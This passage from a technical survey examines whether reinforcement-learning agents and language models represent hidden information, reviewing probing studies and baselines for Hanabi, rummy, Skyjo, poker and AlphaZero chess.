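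The best version of the learning agent took the food in 93.4% of the cases where it should have, and left it alone in 99.3% of the cases where it should not have taken it. Its vision and movements were both relative to its own position and direction. Three other versions used a fixed map for vision, movement or both, and did worse. The researchers trained linear decoders on every layer to predict whether the dominant agent could see the food. The decoders were reliable for three of the four versions, and were more accurate on later layers than on the raw input.

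The later layers had therefore made the answer easier to decode, but the agent didn't have to infer anything out of sight. At the start of each episode, it can see the food and the dominant agent's position and orientation, which determine the answer. The label also matches the sign of the reward exactly, so decoding it doesn't show whether the agent represents what the dominant agent sees or only that this food is bad to eat.

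The behavioural test has a related weakness, because it used every possible starting arrangement, including those from training. The agent trained for 20 million steps in episodes of at most 100 steps, so it played at least 200,000 episodes. With about 26,000 to 32,000 possible arrangements, it would have seen each one at least six times on average. A stronger test would add obstacles that block the dominant agent's view, as in the chimpanzee experiments, and check whether the agent takes the newly hidden food without further training.

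## What do Hanabi agents know about their own cards?

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees everyone's cards except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed it as a benchmark for learning agents. Because an agent's partners can see its cards and are trying to help, their behaviour can reveal much more about hidden cards than an opponent's bet does in poker. Strong agents clearly act on what their partners' hints imply. But no published work seems to have probed an ordinary model-free Hanabi agent for representations of its own cards, so the evidence about what such agents represent is indirect.

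The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds a pile in each colour from 1 to 5 and scores a point per card, so a perfect score is 25. In the two-player game, which most of the research uses, each player holds five cards. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and discarding a card recovers one. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit on its pile, the team loses one of its three lives, and the game ends when it has lost all three.

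### What a red hint reveals

At the start of the game only 1s are playable. Suppose the partner hints "red" and points to a single card. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so if we ignore the cards in view, the card is 30% likely to be playable. But if we see that the partner holds two red 1s, only one of the other eight red cards is a 1, and the probability falls to 12.5%.

If partners hint only playable cards, a player told that a card is green can also be certain that it is playable. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) uses this example and calls the colour *grounded* information, because it would be just as true if the partner gave hints at random. The inference that the card is playable depends on a convention, which an agent can learn only from how its partners behave.

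The two readings correspond to two posteriors. The literal posterior uses the rules, the hints and counting, and treats every remaining deal as equally likely. The convention-based posterior also takes into account how likely the partner was to give this hint for each possible hand:

P(hand | hint) ∝ P(hint | hand) × P_literal(hand)

A convention needn't be strict to be informative. If the partner is seven times as likely to give the red hint when the card is playable as when it isn't, the hint raises the odds that the card is playable from 3:7 to 3:1, which is a probability of 75%.

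Before any hint, a card has 4.57 bits of uncertainty, 2.32 about its colour and 2.25 about its rank. The hint "red" removes the uncertainty about colour. Under the strict convention, the card must be a red 1, which also removes the uncertainty about rank. So about half of the information in this hint comes from the convention. For a probe, the literal posterior sets the public-information floor and the convention-based posterior sets the Bayes ceiling.

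### Beliefs computed outside the policy

Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that calculates its beliefs with an explicit procedure. Before each move, a shared policy chooses an action for every hand the acting player's partner might hold. Both players can work out this plan from public information. After the move, they can rule out every hand for which the plan specified a different action.

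Foerster and colleagues compared three versions of the belief about each card in a player's hand. V0 weights each identity the hints allow by the number of copies remaining, but ignores what the hints reveal about the player's other cards. If two cards in a hand are known to be red 1s and a third is known only to be red, V0 still gives the third card a 3/10 chance of being a 1. V1 subtracts the copies that the other cards probably account for, which lowers the chance to 1/8. V2 also accounts for conventions, by weighting each possibility by how likely it was to have led to the players' actions so far.

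During the agent's games, V2 left 40% less uncertainty about the hands than beliefs based only on grounded information. Foerster and colleagues measured this with the cross-entropy for each card's true identity, which they plot over the game without giving values. They also say that the agent conveys about 40% of the information through conventions, but that is a different quantity. For example, if rules and counting reduced the uncertainty about a card from 4.57 bits to 2.5, and conventions then reduced the remaining uncertainty by 40% to 1.5, conventions would have supplied only about a third of the information gained.

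These beliefs are public, so they leave out the partner's cards, which the agent can see. An agent that counted those cards would start from a better literal posterior than V1, so conventions might add less information.

One of the agent's conventions was easy to identify from its games. A hint of "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner should play their newest card, and the partner did so on their next turn in more than 80% of cases. The hint often gives little literal information about that card, so the floor and ceiling should be far apart in this situation.

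None of this shows that a neural network learned to represent the hidden cards. The procedure computes V2 by Bayes' rule, using an existing policy, and gives the result to the network as an input. A probe might therefore recover only that input.

The baselines in the same study, which are more relevant, were recurrent agents that received V0 or V1 as input and had to learn any conventions for themselves. They averaged 23.62 and 23.92 points, compared with 24.17 for the Bayesian agent. (Teams that ran out of lives kept the points they had already earned.) Foerster and colleagues take the difference as evidence that explicit beliefs work better than implicit ones. But the Bayesian agent also explored differently during training, so we can't infer from the scores how much the baselines' memory contained about their hands.

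### Training an agent to predict its own cards

Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, kept the ordinary recurrent agent but changed its training, because exploration makes hints harder to interpret. An agent learning by trial and error sometimes acts at random, and its partner can't tell a random hint from a meaningful one.

Random exploration makes the red hint less informative. Suppose the partner picks one of the 20 possible actions at random 10% of the time. Otherwise, it gives the red hint in one in ten situations where the card is playable, and never when it isn't. The hint then has probability 0.095 if the card is playable and 0.005 if it isn't. With starting odds of 3:7 that the card is playable, the hint raises the probability to 89%, instead of the 100% it would reach without exploration. Hu and Foerster addressed this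 by showing each agent, during training only, the action its partner would have taken without exploring.

They also tried an auxiliary task, in which an extra output predicts whether each of the agent's own cards is playable, discardable or neither for certain. The labels come from the true hand. They report game scores but not the accuracy of these predictions. With the auxiliary task, the best agent's score in the two-player game rose from 24.01 to 24.08, but the average score in the five-player game fell from 22.06 to 21.47.

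Because this task also trains the recurrent network, a probe on the finished agent would recover information that the labels helped put there. The same would be true of a competitive card agent with a similar prediction head. The scores don't show whether the agent would have had this information without the task. The task might speed up learning without adding to what the network represents, or it might improve the representation in ways that don't help the team score.

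The version without the auxiliary task is a true model-free agent. Hu and Foerster expected a recurrent network to learn an implicit version of the posterior, but probably not the exact one. They released their trained agents, so other researchers could probe them. As with the recurrent baselines described above, the input already includes the V0 belief, so a probe on the activations would need to outperform a probe on that input.

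### Belief networks trained on a finished policy

Another approach leaves the policy untouched and trains a second network to infer the cards. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, froze a trained policy, had it play a large number of games, and trained a separate recurrent network to predict a player's hand from that player's history. This network predicts the oldest card first, then each newer card given the ones before it, so it can represent how the cards depend on one another. Training minimises

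−Σ log p(cᵢ | history, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁),

where cᵢ is the i-th card in the hand. During play, a search procedure samples hands from this network and tries out moves on them.

Hu and colleagues compared the network's predictions over 1,000 games with the grounded belief, which uses only hints and card counts, and with the exact posterior. To compute the exact posterior, a program runs the partner's policy on every hand the player could be holding and removes the hands on which the partner would have acted differently. This is feasible in Hanabi because a five-card hand has fewer than ten million possible identities (25⁵). The network did considerably better than the grounded belief but fell short of the exact posterior, especially late in the game. These results, too, are curves of cross-entropy per card, without quoted values.

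This is the clearest evidence that the history of a Hanabi game contains information about the player's own cards beyond what the hints literally state. But the belief network never takes the policy's activations as input, and it learns the partner's conventions from the true hands. It would have learned the same thing if the policy followed a few fixed rules and represented nothing. In a probing study, the belief network would serve as an upper reference point for the probes, and the exact posterior would be a higher one.

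Search raised the policy's average score from 24.08 to 24.48 with the learned belief and to 24.52 with the exact one. It looks ahead from each sampled hand, so it could improve the moves of a policy that already had the right belief. The higher scores therefore don't show that the policy lacked the information that search used.

A belief network trained on one policy's games may be inaccurate on another's, because the conventions differ. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) tested belief networks on games played by a policy absent from their training and compared them with a network trained on that policy. Researchers have continued to train separate belief networks. In their Hanabi experiments, Sokota and colleagues used a belief network with more than 7 million parameters alongside a policy network with 5.9 million.

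### How Off-Belief Learning removes conventions

In ordinary self-play, an agent learns the value of playing a red card from what happens when it plays one. If its partner tends to hint playable cards, these plays tend to succeed, so the agent learns to treat a "red" hint as an instruction to play. Off-Belief Learning prevents this by changing the hand the agent learns from.

The method starts with a policy π₀ that acts at random, and trains a belief network on π₀'s games. When the learning agent is about to act, the belief network samples a new hand that fits everything the agent has observed. A simulator applies the agent's move to this fictitious hand and lets the partner reply. The learning target is then

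G′ = r′ₜ + r′ₜ₊₁ + max Q(a | τ′ₜ₊₂),

which adds the rewards from the two moves to the agent's best forecast at its next turn (τ′ is its history in the simulated game). In the red-hint example, the card is a 1 in three out of ten fictitious hands. Playing it therefore succeeds 30% of the time in training, however reliably the real partner hints playable cards.

In the simulation, the partner replies using the policy the agent is learning, not π₀, so giving a hint is still worthwhile because the partner will make good use of its literal content. Hu and colleagues prove that if π₀ ignores private information, the method yields a policy that is optimal for players who interpret actions only literally.

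A small game illustrates the difference. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Agents trained by self-play use the light, but about half of the separately trained pairs disagree about what it means and lose 10 points. Agents trained with Off-Belief Learning remove the barrier and score 5 with any partner trained the same way.

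In Hanabi, the level-1 agents scored 20.92 when paired with themselves and 20.85 with independently trained copies. Agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder scored 23.97 with themselves but 2.52 with independently trained copies, because each training run had produced its own conventions. Level 2 repeats the procedure with the level-1 policy as π₀. Its agents interpret a hint as if a level-1 player had given it, and level-1 players tend to share useful facts. Each further level allows one more step of such reasoning, so conventions return gradually.

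The agents' play changes accordingly. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calculates the literal probability that each card an agent played would fail, and compares the average with the actual failure rate. For example, suppose hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and ranks 2 to 5, and eight unseen cards fit that description. If three of them are playable, the literal probability of failure is 5/8. The table combines these results with the agents' scores.

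| Level | Average score with itself | Failures expected from literal information | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.92 | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 23.41 | 15.4% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 23.93 | 19.1% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 24.10 | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 24.16 | 24.1% | 2.4% |

Fukushima and Puphal (2026) report the level-5 score in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*. They traced most of the gap at that level to something very like the red-hint example. When level-5 agents played a card straight after a colour hint pointed to it, 41.1% of those plays should have failed if the hints were taken literally, but only 0.8% did. At level 1, the difference in the same situation was one percentage point.

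When level-1 agents played their newest card without any hint having pointed to it, they failed 13.9 points more often than the literal prediction. A plausible reason is that their partners tend to hint playable cards, so a card that nobody has hinted is less likely than average to be playable. An agent that tracked its partner's habits would have been more cautious. These plays are only 2% of the total, but they suggest that level-1 agents interpret their partners' hints literally.

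### From behaviour to representation

Fukushima and colleagues prove that, if the shuffle is fair and the player uses only what they have observed, a lasting gap shows only that the partner's choices depended on the hidden cards beyond the literal content of the hints. Even a simple scripted player that always plays the hinted card produced a gap of 15.5 points when its partner hinted playable cards. The gap therefore shows that there is something to infer, and so that the Bayes ceiling lies above the floor. Because it doesn't show what the player's network represents, the table doesn't establish that the higher-level agents have inferred their own cards.

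Fukushima and Puphal's interventions share this limitation because they block actions without changing activations. When the researchers stopped level-5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the agents mostly played it a turn later and scored about two points less per game. In normal play, cards with only a known colour failed 62 percentage points less often than the literal prediction when the agent had waited at least four actions since the hint. The agents seem to remember what the hint implied, but if the input lists what past hints have revealed about each card, as it does in the Simplified Action Decoder, they could instead follow a rule such as "play cards when only their colour is known" using only the current input.

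*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) includes a related diagnostic, which measures how much one agent's history helps to predict another agent's action, beyond what the second agent's own history provides. Despite its title, the paper doesn't decode activations, so it doesn't establish what agents know about their own cards. A limited search found no study that trains probes on a Hanabi agent's recurrent state, though one may exist in a thesis or an online post.

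Hanabi would be a very good game for such a study because researchers have already released trained agents and can calculate both the literal and exact posteriors. Choosing what to decode is harder. The most obvious label, whether a card is playable, can already be inferred from the agent's action values, since a strong agent rarely plays a card that fails. A probe for playability should therefore outperform a baseline given those values, or focus on cards the agent isn't about to play.

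A card's rank would be a more demanding label. If the red pile has reached 2, a playable red card must be a 3. An agent that follows the rule "play the hinted card" doesn't need to represent the 3, but a powerful probe could infer it from the agent's plan and the height of the pile. Comparison with a baseline probe given only those two inputs would show whether the activations add any information about rank.

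Probe results also depend on the layer. In both Learned Belief Search and Off-Belief Learning, the agent's recurrent network receives only public information, and the partner's cards enter through separate layers. In the earlier example, in which the partner holds two red 1s, a probe on the recurrent state could at best recover the 30% estimate, while the agent as a whole has enough information to reach 12.5%. Researchers should therefore also probe the layers that receive both kinds of information.

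With Off-Belief Learning, researchers could compare networks that differ mainly in how they interpret the same hints. A probe on a level-1 agent would probably score above the literal floor, even if the network inferred nothing beyond the hints' literal content. Level-1 partners choose useful hints, so in real games their hints carry some information beyond that content. The level-1 network has to represent which cards a hint has pointed to, and a probe trained on the true hands would learn from its labels that these cards are playable more often than the literal posterior implies.

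One way around this is to train the probe only on cards whose playability is certain from the hints and visible cards, so that its labels contain no information about conventions. The researcher would then test it on cards for which the agent has been told only the colour, again excluding cards it is about to play, and use the same recorded games for the level-1 and level-5 networks. If the level-5 network represents a red-hinted card in the same way as a certainly playable one, the probe should classify it as playable, and should do so much less often on the level-1 network. If the two networks gave the same result, level 5 might still be making the inference, because it could encode "probably playable" along a different direction from "certainly playable".

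## Can an opponent's hand be read from a card-playing policy?

An opponent's hand can be partly read from a card-playing policy, though the published evidence doesn't show that the policy had inferred anything. Mohan probed a rummy agent and recovered about six of the opponent's 13 cards, compared with fewer than five for card counting. But the counting baseline ignored cards that the opponent had picked up in plain view, and those alone could account for the difference. *SkyNet* reports that probes of a planning agent for another card game recovered almost nothing about hidden cards, but this may be due to the probes rather than the agent.

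### A policy for Indian Rummy

In two-player Indian Rummy, each player holds 13 cards from a standard deck. On each turn, a player draws either the face-up top card of the open pile or an unknown card from the closed deck, then discards a card face up. To win, a player must arrange all 13 cards into sequences, such as the 5, 6 and 7 of hearts, and sets, such as three kings. One rank, chosen at random for each game, serves as a wildcard. A player's draws and discards can reveal part of their hand. For example, an opponent who takes the 7 of hearts from the open pile probably holds cards that go with it, such as the 6 of hearts or another 7.

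Mohan's agent has no memory. At each decision, it receives 527 numbers, most of which indicate whether each of the 52 cards belongs to each of ten categories. One category is the cards the opponent has discarded and another is the cards the opponent has taken from the open pile, so the agent doesn't have to remember these events. Convolutional layers scan for sequences and sets, and two further layers condense the result into 256 activations, from which the network computes its action scores and value estimate.

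The agent trained against two simple programs using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard model-free method that limits how much each update can change the policy. It received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus small rewards for reducing the points in its own unmatched cards, so the rewards included no direct label for the opponent's hand. After training, it won 53.9% of its games against the strongest of the scripted programs, which it had not played during reinforcement learning.

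### About six cards out of thirteen

Mohan recorded the 256 activations and the opponent's true hand at every decision in 6,000 games, 2,000 against each of three scripted programs. A single linear layer, trained on 80% of the games and tested on the rest, gave each of the 52 cards a score for being in the opponent's hand. The card-counting baseline gave equal probability to every card that wasn't in the agent's hand or among the discards.

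| Method | AUC | Top-13 recall | Opponent's cards found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.500 | 24.9% | 3.2 of 13 |
| Card counting | 0.710 | 37.3% | 4.8 of 13 |
| Linear probe | 0.744 | 47.2% | 6.1 of 13 |

AUC is the probability that a random card from the opponent's hand scores higher than a random card from elsewhere, counting ties as half. Top-13 recall is the share of the opponent's hand that appears among the 13 highest-scoring cards. The probe beat card counting by 3.4 percentage points on AUC and 9.9 on recall.

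Much of the probe's AUC comes from easy comparisons, because the opponent can't hold a card that is in the agent's own hand. Card counting would score 0.71 if it ruled out 42% of the cards the opponent doesn't hold and guessed among the rest (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.71). If the probe ruled out the same cards without error, its score of 0.744 would correspond to an AUC of about 0.56 on the remaining comparisons. If it made errors on the easy comparisons, it must have scored higher than that on the remaining ones. These figures are rough because the number of excluded cards changes during a game. Scoring the probe only on cards that counting can't exclude would measure its performance on the hard comparisons directly.

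### Cards taken in plain view

When the opponent takes the 7 of hearts from the open pile, the rules imply that the card stays in the opponent's hand until the opponent discards it. A baseline that uses only public information should therefore count the card as held by the opponent. Mohan's baseline instead treats it like any card that nobody has seen.

A few such cards would make a large difference. Suppose counting leaves 35 possible cards. The equal-probability baseline then has an expected recall of 13/35, or 37%, very close to the reported figure. Now suppose that three of the opponent's cards are known from the open pile. A better count would put those three first and fill the other ten places at random from the remaining 32 cards, ten of which are in the opponent's hand. On average, it would find

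3 + 10 × (10/32) = 6.1 cards,

which is 47% of the hand and matches the probe. Its AUC would be about 0.78, higher than the probe's.

Mohan doesn't report how many known cards opponents typically held, so the true floor could be anywhere from slightly above the published baseline to above the probe's score. This comparison therefore doesn't establish Mohan's conclusion that the activations identify cards "beyond what public information alone can determine".

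### A probe on the agent's input

The decisive comparison would be with the same linear probe trained on the 527 inputs, but Mohan reports neither this nor a probe on an untrained network. A probe on the inputs could easily recover the known cards by giving a positive weight to "the opponent took this card" and a negative weight to "the opponent discarded this card". It would also have a separate weight from every input to every predicted card, so it could learn that an opponent who takes the 7 of hearts is more likely to hold the 6 of hearts or another 7.

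A linear probe on the inputs couldn't make the meaning of one clue depend on another. If the opponent picks up the 7 of hearts while the agent holds the 8, the 7 can't have completed a natural run of 6, 7 and 8, so a run of 5, 6 and 7 or a set of 7s becomes more likely. But the probe would raise the score of the 5 of hearts by the same amount for the pick-up whether or not the agent held the 8. The network's non-linear layers could combine the two facts, which would give a probe on the activations an advantage.

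A probe on the inputs might also score well above 0.744, which would mean that the network had made the opponent's hand harder to read. There are only 256 activations, and they have to support good play, so they may not retain every fact about 52 cards. For example, one convolutional branch keeps only the strongest response among the four suits at each rank.

Part of Mohan's score may also be unrelated to training, as part of ELMo's was. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports a similar result for a language model trained on sequences of Othello moves. Linear probes for whether each square was black, white or empty had error rates of at least 20%, and were only marginally more accurate than probes on a randomly initialised network.

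### Opponents with fixed habits

All three opponents were fixed programs, and each appeared in both the training and test games, so the probe could learn from the labels how each one played, as in the Kuhn poker example.

Two of the programs try to reduce the points in their unmatched cards. Aces, tens and face cards count 10 points each, and 2s to 9s count their face value, so these opponents probably discard unmatched kings and keep unmatched 2s. A linear probe has a constant term for each card and could learn this preference without using the activations. It could also learn that players keep wildcards, since the agent's input marks them. A fairer baseline would weight the unseen cards by how often these opponents hold them.

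Testing the probe on a program absent from its training data would show how much it relied on the habits of particular programs. Different players can be easy to tell apart. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games*, trained an encoder to summarise records of play in Leduc, a small poker game. From these summaries, a linear classifier correctly identified which of 500 policies had produced a new record in 57.8% of cases, compared with 0.2% for guessing. The records included the player's own cards, so an opponent at the table would have less information.

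One advantage of using fixed programs is that researchers could approximate the posterior by running them on hypothetical hands, much as they do with a partner's policy in Hanabi. The fastest of the three programs takes 26 milliseconds per move, so checking ten moves for 10,000 hands would take about 43 minutes. However, few random hands would reproduce all ten moves, so a practical method would need a better way to select candidate hands.

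A model trained directly on the record of play would be an easier reference to produce. Hein et al., in *Random Forests for Opponent Hand Estimation in Gin Rummy*, trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict each card in an opponent's hand. An agent using its predictions won 61% of games against a heuristic agent without hand estimation. Tracking the opponent seems to have helped Mohan's programs less. One program that differs from another only in choosing the safer discard when its options are otherwise equal beat it by 50.9% to 44.2%, with the rest drawn. The agent therefore had some incentive to track its opponent's hand, but perhaps not a strong one.

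Any information in the activations may have come from imitation rather than reward. Mohan first trained the agent on 10,000 games played by the strongest program, which explicitly tracks its opponent's draws and discards. The network may have learned to represent the opponent's needs while copying that program. Another version, trained without imitation, eventually played about as well, but the published probe results cover only the main agent. Probing both versions would be a simple way to separate the effects of reward and imitation.

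### Hidden totals in Skyjo

The agent in *SkyNet* plays Skyjo, a card game in which low totals win. Card values run from −2 to 12. Each player starts with a grid of 12 face-down cards and turns two of them over. On each turn, a player can replace a card in the grid or turn another one over.

This agent is a contrast case because it is model-based. It follows MuZero, which learns a simulator of the game in its activations and searches through possible futures before each move. The baseline used standard MuZero training. The "belief-aware" version had two extra outputs, which predicted the winner and each player's final rank. It also had a step called *ego conditioning*, which adds information about whose perspective to evaluate, whose turn it is and how many people are playing. Unlike the auxiliary task in Hanabi, the extra outputs were not trained with the hidden cards as labels.

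The probes were linear regressions with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression), fitted to 44,179 decisions from 150 games. Their score is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

A probe's R² can be below 0 on data it wasn't fitted to, if its predictions are worse than always guessing the average. An R² of −1, for example, means its squared error is twice that of guessing the average.

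| Quantity | Baseline | Belief-aware, after ego conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Number of face-down cards | 0.748 | 0.845 |
| Sum of visible cards | 0.477 | 0.539 |
| Sum of the agent's own face-down cards | not above 0 | 0.076 |
| Sum of the opponent's face-down cards | not above 0 | 0.168 |

Even the highest R² for a hidden total, 0.168, reduces the typical error by only about 9% compared with guessing the average. An R² of 0.076 reduces it by about 4%. In the belief-aware version, the activations before ego conditioning also gave no positive R² for either hidden total.

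### What counting could predict in Skyjo

In Skyjo, players don't know their own face-down cards, so an opponent's behaviour can't reveal them the way a bet can in Kuhn poker. The posterior over those cards depends only on how many are face down and which cards have already appeared, so the public-information floor and the Bayes ceiling are the same. Probing for face-down totals can show whether the agent tracks the cards, but not whether it infers anything from its opponent's behaviour.

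Counting the face-down cards should nevertheless predict their totals quite well. The average card in the deck is worth 5.07, so ten face-down cards should total about 51 and two about 10. Suppose the number of face-down cards is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Differences in that number then contribute about 257 to the variance of the total, and differences in card values contribute about 89. Predicting the total as 5.07 times the number of face-down cards would give an R² of 257/(257 + 89), or 0.74.

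The baseline's activations encoded the number of face-down cards with an R² of 0.748. If these are the agent's own cards, as seems likely, a linear probe could have predicted their total by multiplying the decoded number by 5.07. Under the same assumption about how the numbers vary, its R² would have been about 0.748 × 0.74 = 0.55. The published probe for this total had an R² no higher than zero, although the same activations apparently contained enough information to do better.

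The most likely reason is overfitting. Each probe had to fit 512 weights, and the 44,179 decisions came from only 150 games, which contain far fewer independent deals. *SkyNet* also reports an R² of −1.062 for the baseline's probe of the true difference in scores. With a strong enough penalty on large weights, that probe would have predicted roughly the average and scored about zero. These results are therefore poor evidence that the baseline discarded information about hidden cards.

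Overfitting also makes the positive scores harder to interpret. Ego conditioning adds no information about the cards, since their values can't be inferred from whose turn it is, but it may have made existing information easier for the probe to read. It also rescales the activations, which changes the effect of ridge regression's penalty. The belief-aware version played better, winning 75.3% of 1,000 games against the baseline at the same stage of training, but both the extra outputs and the ego conditioning could have contributed. Neither the win rate nor the probe scores show that the agent learned about hidden cards by predicting the winner.

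### Whether reward is enough

The two studies' results appear to conflict. A probe recovered part of the opponent's hand from the rummy policy, which had no extra prediction tasks, while the Skyjo agent seemed to need extra training before a probe found anything. Reward alone may be sufficient in some games, while auxiliary tasks may help in others.

The studies differ in too many ways to support that conclusion. Rummy players know their own hands and reveal something about them through their choices, while Skyjo players don't know the cards in question. One probe ranked 52 cards and the other estimated a total, so AUC and R² can't be compared directly. The rummy probe also used 40 times as many games. Even on its own, the rummy study can't isolate the effect of reward, because its agent first learned by imitation.

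A better experiment would train the same rummy network twice from scratch, once with reward alone and once with an added output that predicts the opponent's hand. It would then run the same probes on both networks and on their inputs, using the same recorded games. If the probes on both networks outperformed those on the inputs by the same amount, the added output made no difference that the probes could detect. If only the probes on the second network outperformed those on the inputs, reward alone was not enough to produce a detectable representation of the opponent's hand for that network and amount of training.

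### Poker and language models

Recent probing work on poker has mostly used language models rather than agents that learned the game from reward. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied a larger version of Kuhn poker with three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting. They had copies of a language model play one another and applied linear probes to a model's activations just before it chose an action. The probes predicted an opponent's card more accurately than either a constant guess or the model's own answer to a direct question.

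The source of this advantage matters more than its size. A player who knows only their own card has a 1 in 19 chance of guessing an opponent's, and seeing the betting should improve those odds. Since the opponents were copies of the same model, the probe could also use betting habits shared by all the players.

Sobotka and colleagues included the control missing from the rummy study. They trained linear predictors directly on the observable facts of the game. In a set of simple two-action games, these predictors did nearly as well as probes on the models' activations at predicting how often an opponent chose each action, which takes little more than counting. But the predictors stayed near chance at identifying which of two described types the opponent was, while probes on the larger models' activations were right more than 75% of the time in the easiest version of that task. This is good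 evidence that the models had transformed the observations into a more readable form, at least in those games.

They also checked whether the decoded probabilities changed correctly during play. After each action, they calculated the change in the log-odds between two possible values of the hidden fact and compared it with the change that Bayes' rule requires. For the opponent's card in poker, the correlation between the decoded and required changes fell to less than half its initial value by the third turn. Accuracy alone could miss this failure, since a probe can predict the right card fairly often even if its probabilities change incorrectly after new evidence. The same test would suit rummy, where each draw and discard should shift the odds by an amount that researchers could estimate.

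In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on more than two million simulated hands of Texas Hold'em. Linear probes identified the category of a player's hand, such as a pair, with about 80% accuracy, and non-linear probes with about 98%. But this category depends only on that player's cards and the shared cards on the table, so it isn't a fact about an opponent. A non-linear probe could also compute the category itself if the activations encoded only the cards.

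The same study probed for *equity*, a hand's estimated chance of winning, while hiding the other players' cards from the model. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with estimates from simulated games. Equity depends on what opponents might hold, but one can estimate it by dealing them random cards, without interpreting their bets. The result is therefore consistent with a model that can judge the strength of its own hand but has learned nothing about what particular opponents hold.

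### Stronger agents without published probes

A brief search found no probes for hidden cards, pieces or dice in the best-known reinforcement-learning agents for Stratego, mahjong, DouDizhu or liar's dice. Probing each agent would require its own baseline, because the agents receive different amounts of help with the hidden information.

DeepNash, the Stratego agent in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, is the closest match to the agents considered so far. Its input already includes some deductions from the rules. For example, if an enemy piece has moved more than one square, the input identifies it as a Scout. A probe for piece types should therefore focus on pieces that the rules leave ambiguous, where any further information has to come from how the opponent arranged and moved them.

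In DouDizhu, a three-player Chinese card game, *DouZero* (2021) gives the agent the combined cards of the other two players and the number each holds, so only the split between their hands is hidden. If one player has ten cards and the other has five, always guessing the first player is right for two-thirds of the cards, so a probe with 67% accuracy would do no better than that guess. DouZero learned by self-play and uses an LSTM to process past moves, which makes it a good candidate for probing. *DouZero+* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) added explicit opponent modelling, so comparing the two could show how much the original had learned without it.

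The mahjong agent in *Suphx* (2020) would be harder to interpret. It first learned from records of human professionals. At the start of reinforcement learning, it could also see the other players' tiles and the tiles still to come, and its designers gradually withdrew this information. A probe might recover hidden tiles from features that the network developed while it could see them. The agent would still have to infer the tiles from ordinary observations in each new game, but a successful probe wouldn't show that it could have learned to do so from reward and those observations alone.

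*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) describes ReBeL, an agent that plays poker and liar's dice, a game of bidding on concealed dice. ReBeL searches over explicit probabilities for what each player might hold, so a probe on its network, like one on the Bayesian agent in Hanabi, could recover beliefs that another part of the system had already calculated.

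## What does probing AlphaZero show when the whole board is visible?

In chess, both players see every piece, so the posterior puts all its weight on the true position. The only things a player can't observe are in the future, such as the opponent's next move. This makes chess a useful comparison with games that have hidden state. If a probe can read a threat from a network's activations but not from the raw board, memory can't explain the difference, so the network must have computed something. Researchers have decoded many threats and some of the network's own later moves from the activations of AlphaZero and similar networks, but the evidence about the opponent's replies is weaker.

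DeepMind's AlphaZero is a model-based agent that learned chess entirely by self-play. It combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the exact rules of chess to try out sequences of moves. The network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the search uses these outputs to decide what to play. The probes examine only the network. But training pushes the network's move probabilities towards those that the search reached after 800 simulations, so the network learns partly by imitating look-ahead, unlike an agent trained on reward alone.

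### Concepts, layers and checkpoints

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) defined a concept as any function that takes a chess position and returns a number. They took some concepts from the code that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, uses to evaluate positions, including its scores for king safety and threats. They programmed another 116, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. Because a program computes every label from the board, the Bayes ceiling is a perfect score, so a low score can't be due to hidden information, as it can in poker.

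AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks of layers, each of which outputs 16,384 activations. For every concept, the researchers fitted a separate probe at each block and at many checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during its million training steps. A probe with 16,384 weights can easily overfit, so they minimised

average squared error + λ · Σ|wᵢ|,

where the wᵢ are the probe's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty makes most of the weights exactly zero, so each probe reads only a small fraction of the activations.

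McGrath and colleagues trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from a pool of 100,000 human games and tested it on 30,000 other positions. Every checkpoint processed the same positions, so rising scores can't come from games becoming more orderly as the agent improves. The studies of Capture the Flag and OpenAI Five left that possibility open. The researchers split the data by position rather than by game, so positions from one game could appear in both the training and test sets, but this probably matters little. If a game has about 80 positions, they had about eight million to choose from, and a training set of 100,000 would average about one position per game.

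McGrath and colleagues list three baselines in the version published in 2022: probes on the raw input, probes on the untrained network, and probes trained on random labels. The random-label probes scored zero everywhere. They score numerical concepts by R². For yes-or-no concepts, they use equal numbers of yes and no examples and report twice the accuracy minus one, so guessing scores 0 and 90% accuracy scores 0.8.

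Probes for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position had an R² above 0.75 after ten blocks in networks trained for at least 64,000 steps. The researchers show the other scores mainly as colour plots and describe them in words.

| Concept | Result |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's overall evaluation | R² above 0.75 after ten blocks |
| The player to move can capture the opponent's queen | High accuracy |
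| The opponent threatens checkmate in one move | High accuracy, rising throughout the network |
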